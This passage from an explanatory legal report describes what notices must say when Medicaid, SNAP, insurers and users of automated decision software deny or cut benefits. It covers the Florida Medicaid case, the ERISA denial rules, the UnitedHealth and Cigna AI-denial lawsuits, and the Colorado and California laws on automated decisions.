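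Her test was whether a recipient could use the letter to judge if the decision was accurate. The plaintiffs' *Answer Brief* (Florida Health Justice Project, 2026) traces this standard to *Goldberg* and to *Mullane*, a 1950 Supreme Court case on notice and the chance to object. Her order requires each letter to make clear whose coverage is ending and to give the household size, the income the state counted, the category the person was in and the reason for any change of category. Knowing the category can help a recipient spot a mistake that the income figure alone would not reveal. For example, a woman who has recently given birth qualifies for a time under a higher income limit. If the state moves her out of that category too early, a letter that gives her income as the reason hides the error, because her income may not have changed.

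Because the calculation had been deleted, it was hard to require each letter to state the exact income limit. The judge let the state link to a table of limits instead, but the table has to include the deductions. Suppose the limit is $1,900 a month, the state ignores $150 of income, and it denies benefits to a woman who earns $2,000. She qualifies, because only $1,850 of her income counts. If the letter listed her income as $2,000 and the table listed the limit as $1,900, she would wrongly conclude that she was ineligible. With the $150 included, the table would show a limit of $2,050, and she could see that the state had made a mistake.

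The judge did not restore everyone's coverage, because many of the 500,000 were over the limit. She distinguished the case from *K.W.* and others in which a state had changed its policy without proper notice. Instead, she ordered Florida to send corrected letters and to restore coverage, until the hearing decision, for anyone who asked for a hearing in time. The state argued that its terminations came from applying the law and so fell under the exception for disputes over law or policy. She replied that nearly any termination applies some law, and that these rested on facts about income and households. This reading should also help people who dispute what an agency's software has recorded about them.

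Florida appealed and asked to suspend the order. The appeals court refused in April. According to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*, the state then had until May 1 to send corrected letters to people without coverage or reinstate them. At trial, the state had said new letters would come in the final year of a six-year, $183 million computer replacement. Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* that the state had fixed the letters by July. Agencies often blame old software for vague letters, and this case gives courts more reason to doubt that explanation.

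On November 4, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the ruling and left the order in place. The National Health Law Program, which represents the plaintiffs, records the decision on its page *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* that the judges had called the letters confusing at the August hearing. The decision is binding precedent in that circuit, but it concerns terminations over income. An agency that cuts services because of a risk score could argue that its "reasons" are harder to reduce to a few figures.

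### More letters under the 2025 law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, will make adverse decisions more frequent. States that expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must soon check those adults' eligibility every six months instead of every year. From January 2027 at the latest, many of them must also show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or prove that they are exempt.

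The law adds another letter for the work requirement. A state that can't confirm someone's hours must send a notice of noncompliance that explains how to prove compliance or an exemption, and must keep the person covered for 30 days while they respond. If they don't respond, the state must check whether they qualify on another basis before sending a termination notice with the right to a hearing. One missing record can thus lead to a request for proof and then a decision, in separate letters with different deadlines, and the person has to tell them apart.

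Many of these terminations will not show whether the person was eligible. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a termination for a reason such as an unreturned form is a "procedural disenrollment". An accurate letter in such a case would name the missing document and avoid suggesting that the agency had found the person ineligible. Frequent checks also make outdated addresses more harmful, because the agency may not have to give advance notice if its mail is returned. In June 2026 the federal government amended that exception so that it expires in October 2034, when other rules are due to replace it.

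The law also ended Medicaid eligibility for several groups of lawfully present immigrants from October 2026. *In Florida, immigrant Medicaid crackdown ensnares eligible families* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that people who still qualified were also removed from Medicaid. A letter that cites only the change in law doesn't help them much. They need to know which immigration status the agency has on record, because that is what they would have to correct.

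The law extended SNAP's work rules to adults up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14, and removed exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had been in foster care. Adults who don't meet the rules can usually get only three months of benefits in three years. From October 2027, most states with high payment error rates must also pay part of the cost of benefits, which gives them a reason to check cases more aggressively. The required contents of a SNAP notice have not changed to match. FNS, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, publishes a model termination letter that explains how a household can avoid the cut or get its benefits back when that is possible.

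### Federal guidance on AI in eligibility work

Federal guidance on AI in these programs is less detailed than the rules on notices. In January 2024 FNS told states they could automate routine SNAP tasks, but that work requiring discretion belonged to public employees hired on merit. That April, the departments that oversee SNAP and Medicaid each published broader advice on AI in public benefits, under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

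An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, treats AI as "high-impact" when it is a main basis for decisions about access to government services. The memo calls for human oversight of such AI and a way to appeal its decisions. But it applies to federal agencies' own systems, and states make most Medicaid and SNAP decisions. A state that uses AI to end someone's coverage must therefore mainly follow the same notice and hearing rules that applied to Florida's 35-year-old mainframe.

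## What insurance law requires an insurer to say

An insurer decides whether to cover a person, what to charge them and, later, whether to pay their claims. Different laws govern the notice for each decision, and no single federal law requires insurers to explain every refusal, as ECOA does for lenders. The FCRA covers refusals and prices, but only when the insurer used a consumer report. State law fills some of the gaps. For health claims, federal rules require more detailed reasons than a lender has to give.

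### Refusals, prices and credit reports

Under the FCRA, an insurer takes adverse action when it refuses or cancels a policy, raises the charge or worsens the terms. If it does so because of a consumer report, it must send the same kind of notice as a lender. Consumer reports include credit files and the insurance claim histories that data companies sell.

A new customer has no earlier price to compare with, so it is less obvious when a price is an "increase". The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which decided two cases about car insurance. Ajene Edo had applied to GEICO, which sold policies through four subsidiaries at different rates. After checking his credit score, GEICO offered him a standard policy that cost more than its best ones. It sent no notice because it had calculated that it would have made the same offer with a "neutral"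 score, which ignored his credit history. Safeco had charged Charles Burr and Shannon Massey more than its best rates, and sent no notice because it thought a first price could never be an increase.

The justices rejected Safeco's reading. They adopted the government's example of a gas station owner who charges drivers he dislikes more than the posted price. Such a driver pays an increased price even on a first visit. But they agreed with GEICO that an insurer owes a new customer notice only if the credit report raised the price above what it would have been without the report. Edo lost because his report had not done so. Burr and Massey lost because they sought damages that required at least recklessness, and Safeco's mistake was reasonable.

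Under the ruling, an insurer need not notify some people who overpay because of errors in their credit files. Suppose an insurer would charge a woman $1,200 a year if it ignored her credit. Her excellent credit should lower the price to $900, but her file contains a stranger's unpaid debt, so the insurer quotes $1,100. She overpays by $200, and the insurer owes her no notice because $1,100 is less than $1,200.

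The justices acknowledged this loophole but accepted it because comparing every price with the best available rate would require insurers to send notices to most customers, who would come to treat them as junk mail. Justice Stevens objected that insurers choose their own neutral score and can set it low, so that few people fall below it. An insurer that turns away everyone without a credit report would never owe a notice about a first price, because it would not have offered the customer any insurance without the report.

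At renewal, the insurer compares the new price with the customer's previous price. If the woman's premium rises from $1,100 to $1,150 because her score fell, the insurer must tell her, even though she still pays less than $1,200. If the price stays the same, the insurer doesn't have to send another notice.

To follow this ruling, an insurer that sets prices with an AI model has to price each new customer with and without the credit data. If the model has learned to use credit in combination with hundreds of other inputs, there can be several reasonable ways to remove it, and the insurer's choice of method affects who gets a notice. The FCRA also requires a notice to borrowers who get worse terms than other customers, but that requirement applies only to credit, not insurance.

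### State rules on refusals and prices

An FCRA notice identifies where the data came from but doesn't explain the insurer's decision. California and a number of other states require that explanation under a model act they adopted from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators. Under California's version, an insurer that declines or ends a person's coverage must give specific reasons in writing or tell the person that they can ask for them. The person has 90 business days to ask, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer. The answer must include the items of information behind the reasons and the names of the organizations that supplied them, neither of which ECOA requires a lender to provide.

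The model act covers prices less fully. An offer of life or health insurance at more than the standard rate counts as an adverse decision. For car and home insurance, a higher rate counts only if the insurer based it on information that differs from what the applicant supplied.

Many states have a separate law on credit scores in car and home insurance, based on a model from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. These laws require the insurer to describe up to four factors that most influenced an adverse decision, and "poor credit history" is too general to qualify. But insurers may use a credit bureau's standard descriptions, which can be as hard to interpret as the factors in a lender's letter.

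Customers also need time to find another insurer. In New York, a company that decides not to renew a personal car or home policy must generally send the specific reason between 45 and 60 days before the policy ends.

### New York's 2024 letter on AI

New York's Department of Financial Services has explained how its notice rules apply when an insurer uses AI. Its first letter, in 2019, dealt with life insurance. Its second, dated July 11, 2024 (Mayer Brown, *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance*, 2024), covers outside consumer data and AI in all lines of insurance. In it, the department tells insurers to test their systems for unfair discrimination and to show that the data they use are actuarially valid.

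Under the 2024 letter, an insurer's notices should disclose whether it uses AI in underwriting or pricing, whether it obtained data about the person from outside vendors, and that the person can ask which specific data led to the decision. When the insurer refuses someone or charges them more, its reasons must include the information it relied on and the source. It can't give vague reasons because a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. This rule limits trade secrecy more firmly than the ruling Idaho's Medicaid recipients had to get from a judge.

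The letter is guidance, though Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advises insurers to read it as a sign of what the department will enforce. Colorado, by contrast, regulates insurers' use of AI through binding rules. New York's letter also applies only to underwriting and pricing, as Willkie's *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) points out, so it doesn't help a customer whose insurer uses AI to reject a claim.

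### What a claim denial must contain

For most types of insurance, state law requires an insurer to give a reasonable explanation when it denies a claim. California requires the insurer to list every ground for the denial, with the facts and the law behind each one. Maryland's regulations on benefit claims require the insurer to give the specific reasons for the denial and the policy terms it relied on.

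Health coverage from a private employer falls mainly under a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). The statute requires specific reasons for a denial in language the member can understand, according to the Employee Benefits Security Administration, the federal agency that enforces it. The details are in 29 CFR 2560.503-1, which the eCFR's *Claims procedure* page reproduces. A health plan's denial notice must give:

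- the specific reasons
- the plan provisions on which the plan based the denial
- any additional information the member needs to supply, and why it is necessary
- the appeal procedure and deadlines, and the right to sue if the appeal fails
- any internal rule or guideline the plan relied on, or an offer to send it free of charge
- for denials based on medical necessity, the clinical reasoning applied to the member's own circumstances, or an offer to send that free of charge.

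A lender that denies credit doesn't have to say what additional information might change the result.

The plan generally has 72 hours to decide an urgent request, 15 days to decide other requests made before treatment, and 30 days to decide a claim for care the member has already received. It can take another 15 days for non-urgent decisions in some circumstances. If the plan approved a course of treatment and then decides to end it early, it must notify the member soon enough for them to appeal and get a decision before the treatment ends. Medicaid recipients get similar advance notice. A member whose plan doesn't follow the required procedures can go to court without finishing the plan's own appeals.

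The Affordable Care Act added further requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal claims and appeals and external review processes* (2020) applies them to group plans and insurers, except "grandfathered" plans, which mostly date from before the act. A notice must identify the claim, give any denial code with its meaning and describe the standard the plan used. It must also explain how to get an external review and where to find consumer help. Reinhart's *Health Care Reform*, a law firm's summary of the original rule, lists the diagnosis and treatment codes as part of every notice. The government amended the rule in 2011, partly to protect patients' privacy, so members now have to request those codes.

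### Explaining "not medically necessary"

In a hypothetical case, a woman with back pain is covered by her employer's health plan, and her doctor asks the plan to approve an MRI. The plan replies only that the scan is "not medically necessary". She can't tell whether the plan doubts that she is in pain, wants her to try something else first, or is missing a page of her records. The table shows how the plan could meet each requirement of the ERISA rule.

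| What the plan must cover | A notice she can use |
|---|---|
| Specific reason | We did not approve an MRI of your lower back because your records show only two weeks of physical therapy. |
| Plan provision | Section 6.2 of your plan covers scans only when they are medically necessary. |
| Guideline | Our guideline for back pain covers an MRI after six weeks of treatment without improvement, or immediately if there are warning signs such as leg weakness. We have enclosed a copy. |
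| Clinical reasoning | Your doctor's notes from March 3 record normal strength in both legs and no other warning signs, so the exception does not apply. |
| Missing information | If you have had more therapy, send us the therapist's records so we can see whether you have completed six weeks. If your legs have become weak, ask your doctor to tell us right away. |
| Appeal | You have 180 days to appeal. The enclosed page explains how, and describes your right to sue if we deny the appeal. |

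The plan could lawfully shorten this notice by offering to send the guideline and the clinical reasoning on request. It would still have to state in the notice what information is missing, which is probably what she needs most. With the full notice, she may find that her therapist never sent the last four weeks of records. She may also learn that she has to wait, in which case an appeal would waste her time.

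The notice is useful only if it gives the plan's actual reason for rejecting the request. If software rejected the request because the clinic had entered a diagnosis code that wasn't on the plan's list for MRIs, and nobody read the notes, the paragraph about therapy would be plausible but false. A faithful notice would name the code, which the clinic might be able to correct the same day.

### The federal rule on prior authorization

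The MRI request is an example of prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, issued a rule on these decisions in January 2024. Since January 2026, the rule has required certain payers to give the doctor or other provider a specific reason for each refusal, whether the request came by fax, phone or computer.

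The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace traditional Medicare), Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and insurers on the federal marketplace. For the private companies that manage Medicaid and children's coverage, it starts with the first contract year that begins in 2026. It doesn't apply to prescription drugs or to ordinary employer plans, so the woman in the example would have to rely on ERISA.

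Most of these payers must now decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard requests within seven calendar days, although they can sometimes extend the deadline. Medicare Advantage plans previously had 14 days for standard requests. The new deadlines don't apply to marketplace insurers.

CMS said a specific reason could include, for example, the coverage criterion, an explanation of why the documents were insufficient, or a record showing that the patient had already received a similar service. These reasons go to the provider, and the rule doesn't change the separate notices that patients receive, so a patient may learn more from the doctor's office than from their own letter. This makes some sense because the doctor usually has the missing evidence, but the patient may not learn the specific reason unless the office passes it on.

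Payers must also publish yearly figures on how many requests they approve and deny and how long decisions take. The required figures don't break down denials by reason, so outsiders can't use them to check whether an insurer gives everyone the same vague explanation.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023.

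The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care they will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of doctors' judgment. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. If staff had to meet that target, they would have had little room to depart from the prediction, even though the tool only made suggestions. The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and very few patients appealed.

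UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the company said its care-support staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan.

Federal Medicare law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the judge let them sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends partly on whether the company told its members the truth about who would decide.

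*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce records of staff incentives and of its AI review board's oversight, but it can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish that the tool caused the increase.

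No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that members paid for a review by doctors that they didn't get. In August the two sides were arguing over UnitedHealth's attempt to use a new defense, the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company waited too long to raise it. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

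Medicare Advantage patients don't get the ERISA notice because the program has its own rules, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation* guidance. A plan must usually give patients a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before it stops covering their care in a nursing facility. The notice gives the date coverage ends and explains how to appeal. The plan has to send a detailed explanation, with the facts of the patient's case, only after the patient appeals. A family therefore has to decide whether to appeal before learning the reasons for the decision.

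### The Cigna lawsuits

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. Cigna doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a ProPublica investigation cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

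Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argue that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors never looked at patients' files. Cigna calls the ProPublica article misleading and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one probably matters less to the members than whether a doctor considered their case. An insurer can give the same false account of a doctor's review whether it uses a simple list of matching codes or an advanced AI model.

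The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claims for benefits. Some plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA and competed unfairly, because its own terms required a doctor's evaluation, Courthouse News reported.

In April 2026 the U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class certification and Cigna until December 23 to respond. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx class action, in Connecticut. Neither court had ruled on whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

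### State laws on AI in coverage review

California responded to such allegations with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Health plans and insurers may use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's request and the patient's own history and circumstances.

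The law also bars a tool from basing its determination solely on a group dataset. The plaintiffs describe nH Predict as making predictions only from the recovery times of similar patients, which would seem to violate that rule. In February 2024, CMS similarly told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient.

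Several states passed related laws in 2025. Maryland's law resembles California's. Texas bars the companies that review care from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, though they may use one for administrative work. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Nebraska forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a denial.

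These laws mostly regulate who makes the decision, and do less to change what the patient is told. Under SB 1120, an insurer must describe its use of AI in its written policies and procedures, but doesn't have to mention it in the denial letter. Older California law already requires the letter to explain the clinical reasons and the criteria. Nebraska requires insurers to tell members if they use AI in reviews, but members can't learn from a general disclosure whether AI affected their own case. A patient who sees a doctor's name on a letter still can't tell whether the doctor studied the file or quickly approved the software's answer.

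Many patients also fall outside these laws. ERISA generally prevents states from regulating employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own money, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A Californian in either type of plan has to rely on the federal notice rules and, as in the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, on what the plan's documents promised.

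## New laws on automated decisions in Colorado, California and Europe

The notice rules for credit, benefits and insurance apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. Newer laws apply only when an institution uses software to make the decision or help make it. They require the institution to explain what the software did, which data it used and how to have a person reconsider the result.

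Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is the most complete American example of a law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 law against discrimination by AI that the state never put into practice.

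### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines an "adverse outcome" as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces what a person gets in one of seven fields, including lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. A worse price can also count, but only if it is likely to limit or effectively deny the person's access compared with what similar customers get. If similar borrowers pay 10%, a quote of 11% is probably not an adverse outcome, but a quote of 30% probably is, because the borrower may be unable to afford the loan.

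The law covers technology that computes something from personal data and helps someone make a decision about an individual. An old scoring formula can count, because the law isn't limited to machine learning. The law excludes calculators, databases and simple spreadsheets that a person has to analyze.

The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is hard to establish when a person and a model both take part. A loan officer who sees a low score, reads the applicant's bank statements and denies the loan may not know how much the score mattered.

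On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules that presume software influenced a decision if it produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about the person and the business reviewed that output before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about hiring, quotes the adopted text. To rebut the presumption, the business needs evidence that the person deciding independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to a decision that went against the software's output. The August draft applied the presumption only when the output matched the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

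The bank in the example could probably rebut the presumption by showing that the officer studied the statements. The law would then not apply, and the applicant might never hear about the score. This gives lenders a reason to review files carefully. But the lender is the first to decide whether its own evidence is good enough, and an applicant who doesn't know about a score is unlikely to challenge it.

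The law also changes less in insurance and health care than its list of fields suggests. An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms and outside consumer data automatically counts as complying with the new act in its insurance business. The state insurance commissioner may write separate rules on what insurers must tell customers.

Health plans, state Medicaid programs and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are also exempt from most of the act. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus more detail when software decides who gets financial assistance with medical bills. The law would therefore do very little for the man who lost 12 hours of home care or the woman whose plan refused an MRI.

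Food assistance has no such exemption. But the act applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which describes a contractor more clearly than a state agency. In practice, the act will therefore probably affect lenders and banks most.

### AI that only delivers the message

The act's definition of a consequential decision excludes routine processes that don't materially influence the result, including "communication of decisions". A lender's chatbot that tells a customer about a denial is therefore not making a consequential decision, even if a language model writes every sentence. The lender must still send a proper disclosure about the denial, but the act doesn't separately require it to explain how the chatbot works or offer a review of what the chatbot told the customer.

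The exclusion stops applying when the chatbot begins to affect the outcome. For example, a bank's voice agent might call a man to tell him that the bank has refused his loan, then ask about other income and feed his answer into a new score. At that point the agent is helping to make a new decision as well as communicating the first. If the new score leads to a second refusal, the bank owes him a disclosure about that refusal.

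A separate exclusion covers a general chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured, contracted for or intended it for use in consequential decisions, and if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output that way. An independent assistant that helps someone understand a denial letter will usually meet the first condition. Even if its policy lacks the ban, the assistant doesn't influence the lender's decision by explaining it afterwards.

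The law is less clear when a loan officer pastes an application into a general chatbot and asks whether to approve it. The developer may have forbidden this use, but the officer arguably intends it, and the statute refers to what "a person" intends without specifying which person. If the exclusion does not apply, the bank has the same duties as if it had bought a scoring system.

Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on the same day. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must tell users they are talking to AI and may not present its output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. An assistant can still help someone draft an appeal, but its operator can't market the result as a lawyer's work.

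### What the disclosure must contain

Before a business uses covered software, it must give consumers a clear notice that it does so. A prominent public posting or link is enough. Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, it must give the affected person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- simple instructions for requesting the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
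- an explanation of the rights to correct data and to request human review.

According to Staney, the adopted rules give the business 15 days to supply the additional information if the person asks for it. The business may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person when it does.

The statute does not expressly require reasons, so a lender could write, "An automated system scored your application, and we relied on the score." This notice describes the decision and the software's role but gives the applicant nothing to correct or improve.

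The department's first draft went much further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which it filed in August 2026, required the disclosure to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. It also required a business to:

- give the person's score, and the data behind it, if the score was a principal reason
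- identify any inference that was a principal reason, and the data behind it
- name any factor that had led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580
- tell the person if information was missing, and what the business would need to decide.

In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because a model scores her 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. The landlord would have to tell her the score and that it came from her rental history and credit score. In another, a bank sends a customer's card debt to collections after inferring from his location, credit score and payment history that he is unlikely to repay. If the bank had to tell him that it used his location, he could ask whether location was a stand-in for race. An ordinary collections letter would give him no reason to suspect this.

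One of the draft's examples of a specific reason was less informative. An applicant given the reason "credit score and length of employment" wouldn't know whether the problem was the score, the time in the job or both.

Under the same draft, a business would not have complied if it could not explain how its software had used a person's data or could not give accurate reasons for the result. The CFPB had taken a similar position on lenders in the circular it withdrew in 2025. Colorado's department revised its August draft in October and again before adoption, so the August wording shows how the department first read the statute but is not a guide to the final duties. The statute by itself is less demanding, because a business can truthfully describe a model's role without understanding why the model gave a low score.

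### When a federal credit notice is enough

A lender that sends the notices required by ECOA and the FCRA doesn't have to send a separate Colorado disclosure if those notices also contain what Colorado requires. Ordinary notices usually don't, because federal law doesn't require the lender to mention that it used software or to offer human review.

The August draft resolved much of the overlap. A lender could rely on its federal notice for the description of the decision as long as it added instructions for requesting more information and an explanation of the person's Colorado rights, and sent everything within 30 days of the decision. For the woman in the earlier example whose income was too low for a car loan, the lender could keep income as the stated reason and add a paragraph like this:

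> We used an automated system to score your application, and the score affected our decision. You can ask us which system we used and what information about you went into it. You can also correct wrong information and ask a trained employee to reconsider. You can find out how at the link or phone number below.

This paragraph is short, but the lender needs working systems to support it. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, told the attorney general that even this approach would require lenders to draft the text, build it into their software, coordinate with outside companies and train staff.

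Colorado's disclosure overlaps with the federal notice only when the lender has to send one. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. A bank that ends or restricts help for a borrower who is already behind on payments may not owe an ECOA notice, so Colorado's disclosure could be the only explanation the borrower gets.

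### Correction and human review

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask how to see and correct wrong personal data that the business used. The right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If Terry Fischl applied for his car loan in Colorado in 2027, he could correct the credit report that listed his current job as a past one, but he couldn't demand that the lender change a prediction that he would default. He would have to correct the job record and then ask the lender to reconsider.

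The act requires the business to offer that reconsideration through "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer may not default to the software's output. The business must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

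"Primary evidence" is the most useful part of this definition. An employee who looks only at a dashboard with a low score and a list of factors is reviewing the software's summary. If the applicant says the bank misread her income, the reviewer has to look at her pay stubs or tax return.

Under the adopted rules, the business must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review, Staney reports. The ban on AI makes it harder for the business to run the file through a similar model and present the result as a second opinion. It also seems to rule out harmless help, such as software that finds the relevant page in a 200-page file. An applicant who receives the disclosure on day 30 and asks for review at once may wait two and a half months after the denial for an answer, and by then a car buyer has probably borrowed elsewhere or given up.

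The phrase "commercially reasonable" lets a business refuse some requests for review, and the adopted rules set out when it can, according to PYMNTS. The standard probably makes review more likely for a refused mortgage than for a refused $300 store card. How many mistakes such reviews correct depends on how reviewers behave.

### Objections, enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Lenders objected to the law's scope. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) argued that the law is far broader than California's regulations or European data protection law, and that it captures routine processes that federal financial laws already govern. Lenders get no exemption like the one for insurers. AFSA made the comparison with Europe in July, and it is weaker now that a new EU directive on consumer credit applies.

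Other businesses wanted more time. At the public hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other industry groups raised concerns about the short preparation period and possible conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that duties should start at least 12 months after the final rules. The department had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber noted that the promise isn't binding. Crenshaw also criticized the department for not estimating what the rules would cost.

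The complaint about time is partly justified, because the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before the law takes effect. It is less justified for the basic disclosure, because businesses have been able to read the required contents in the statute since May.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organization, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and testified at the hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people also have to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate possible errors in them. This objection addresses the statute's main weakness, which is that people can learn from a list of data categories what the software used, but not which item led to the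 denial.

Enforcement may be the law's larger weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so an applicant who gets a useless disclosure can't sue under it as Fischl sued under ECOA. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

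A lawsuit has also suspended enforcement for now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that the new act replaces. A court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules, Staney reports. As of early December 2026, Colorado's rules were adopted but not yet final. Businesses will still have duties on January 1, but there may be nobody who can enforce them that day.

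### California's narrower rules

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses of a certain size or with large data operations, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million. They cover lending and health care but not insurance or public benefits.

California's rules also cover software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The loan officer who reads the bank statements would therefore take the bank outside California's rules, while in Colorado the bank would start with a presumption against it.

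The two states also differ in when businesses must give consumers details. Colorado requires only a brief notice before the decision and a fuller message after a denial. California requires a more detailed notice before the business uses the software, describing which kinds of data affect the output, how the business uses the output, what role people play and how the business would decide if the consumer opted out. After the decision, the consumer can ask how the software used their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

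An early notice helps someone who wants to avoid automated decisions, but an applicant can't know in advance that their income will be the problem. California doesn't require the denial letter to include the explanation, so an applicant who is turned down has to know about the right of access and use it to find out why.

The regulations also leave out much of the lending market. They are based on California's privacy act, which exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes most of what a loan applicant gives a bank. Most people denied credit in California will still learn the reasons mainly from the federal notices.

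### European data protection law

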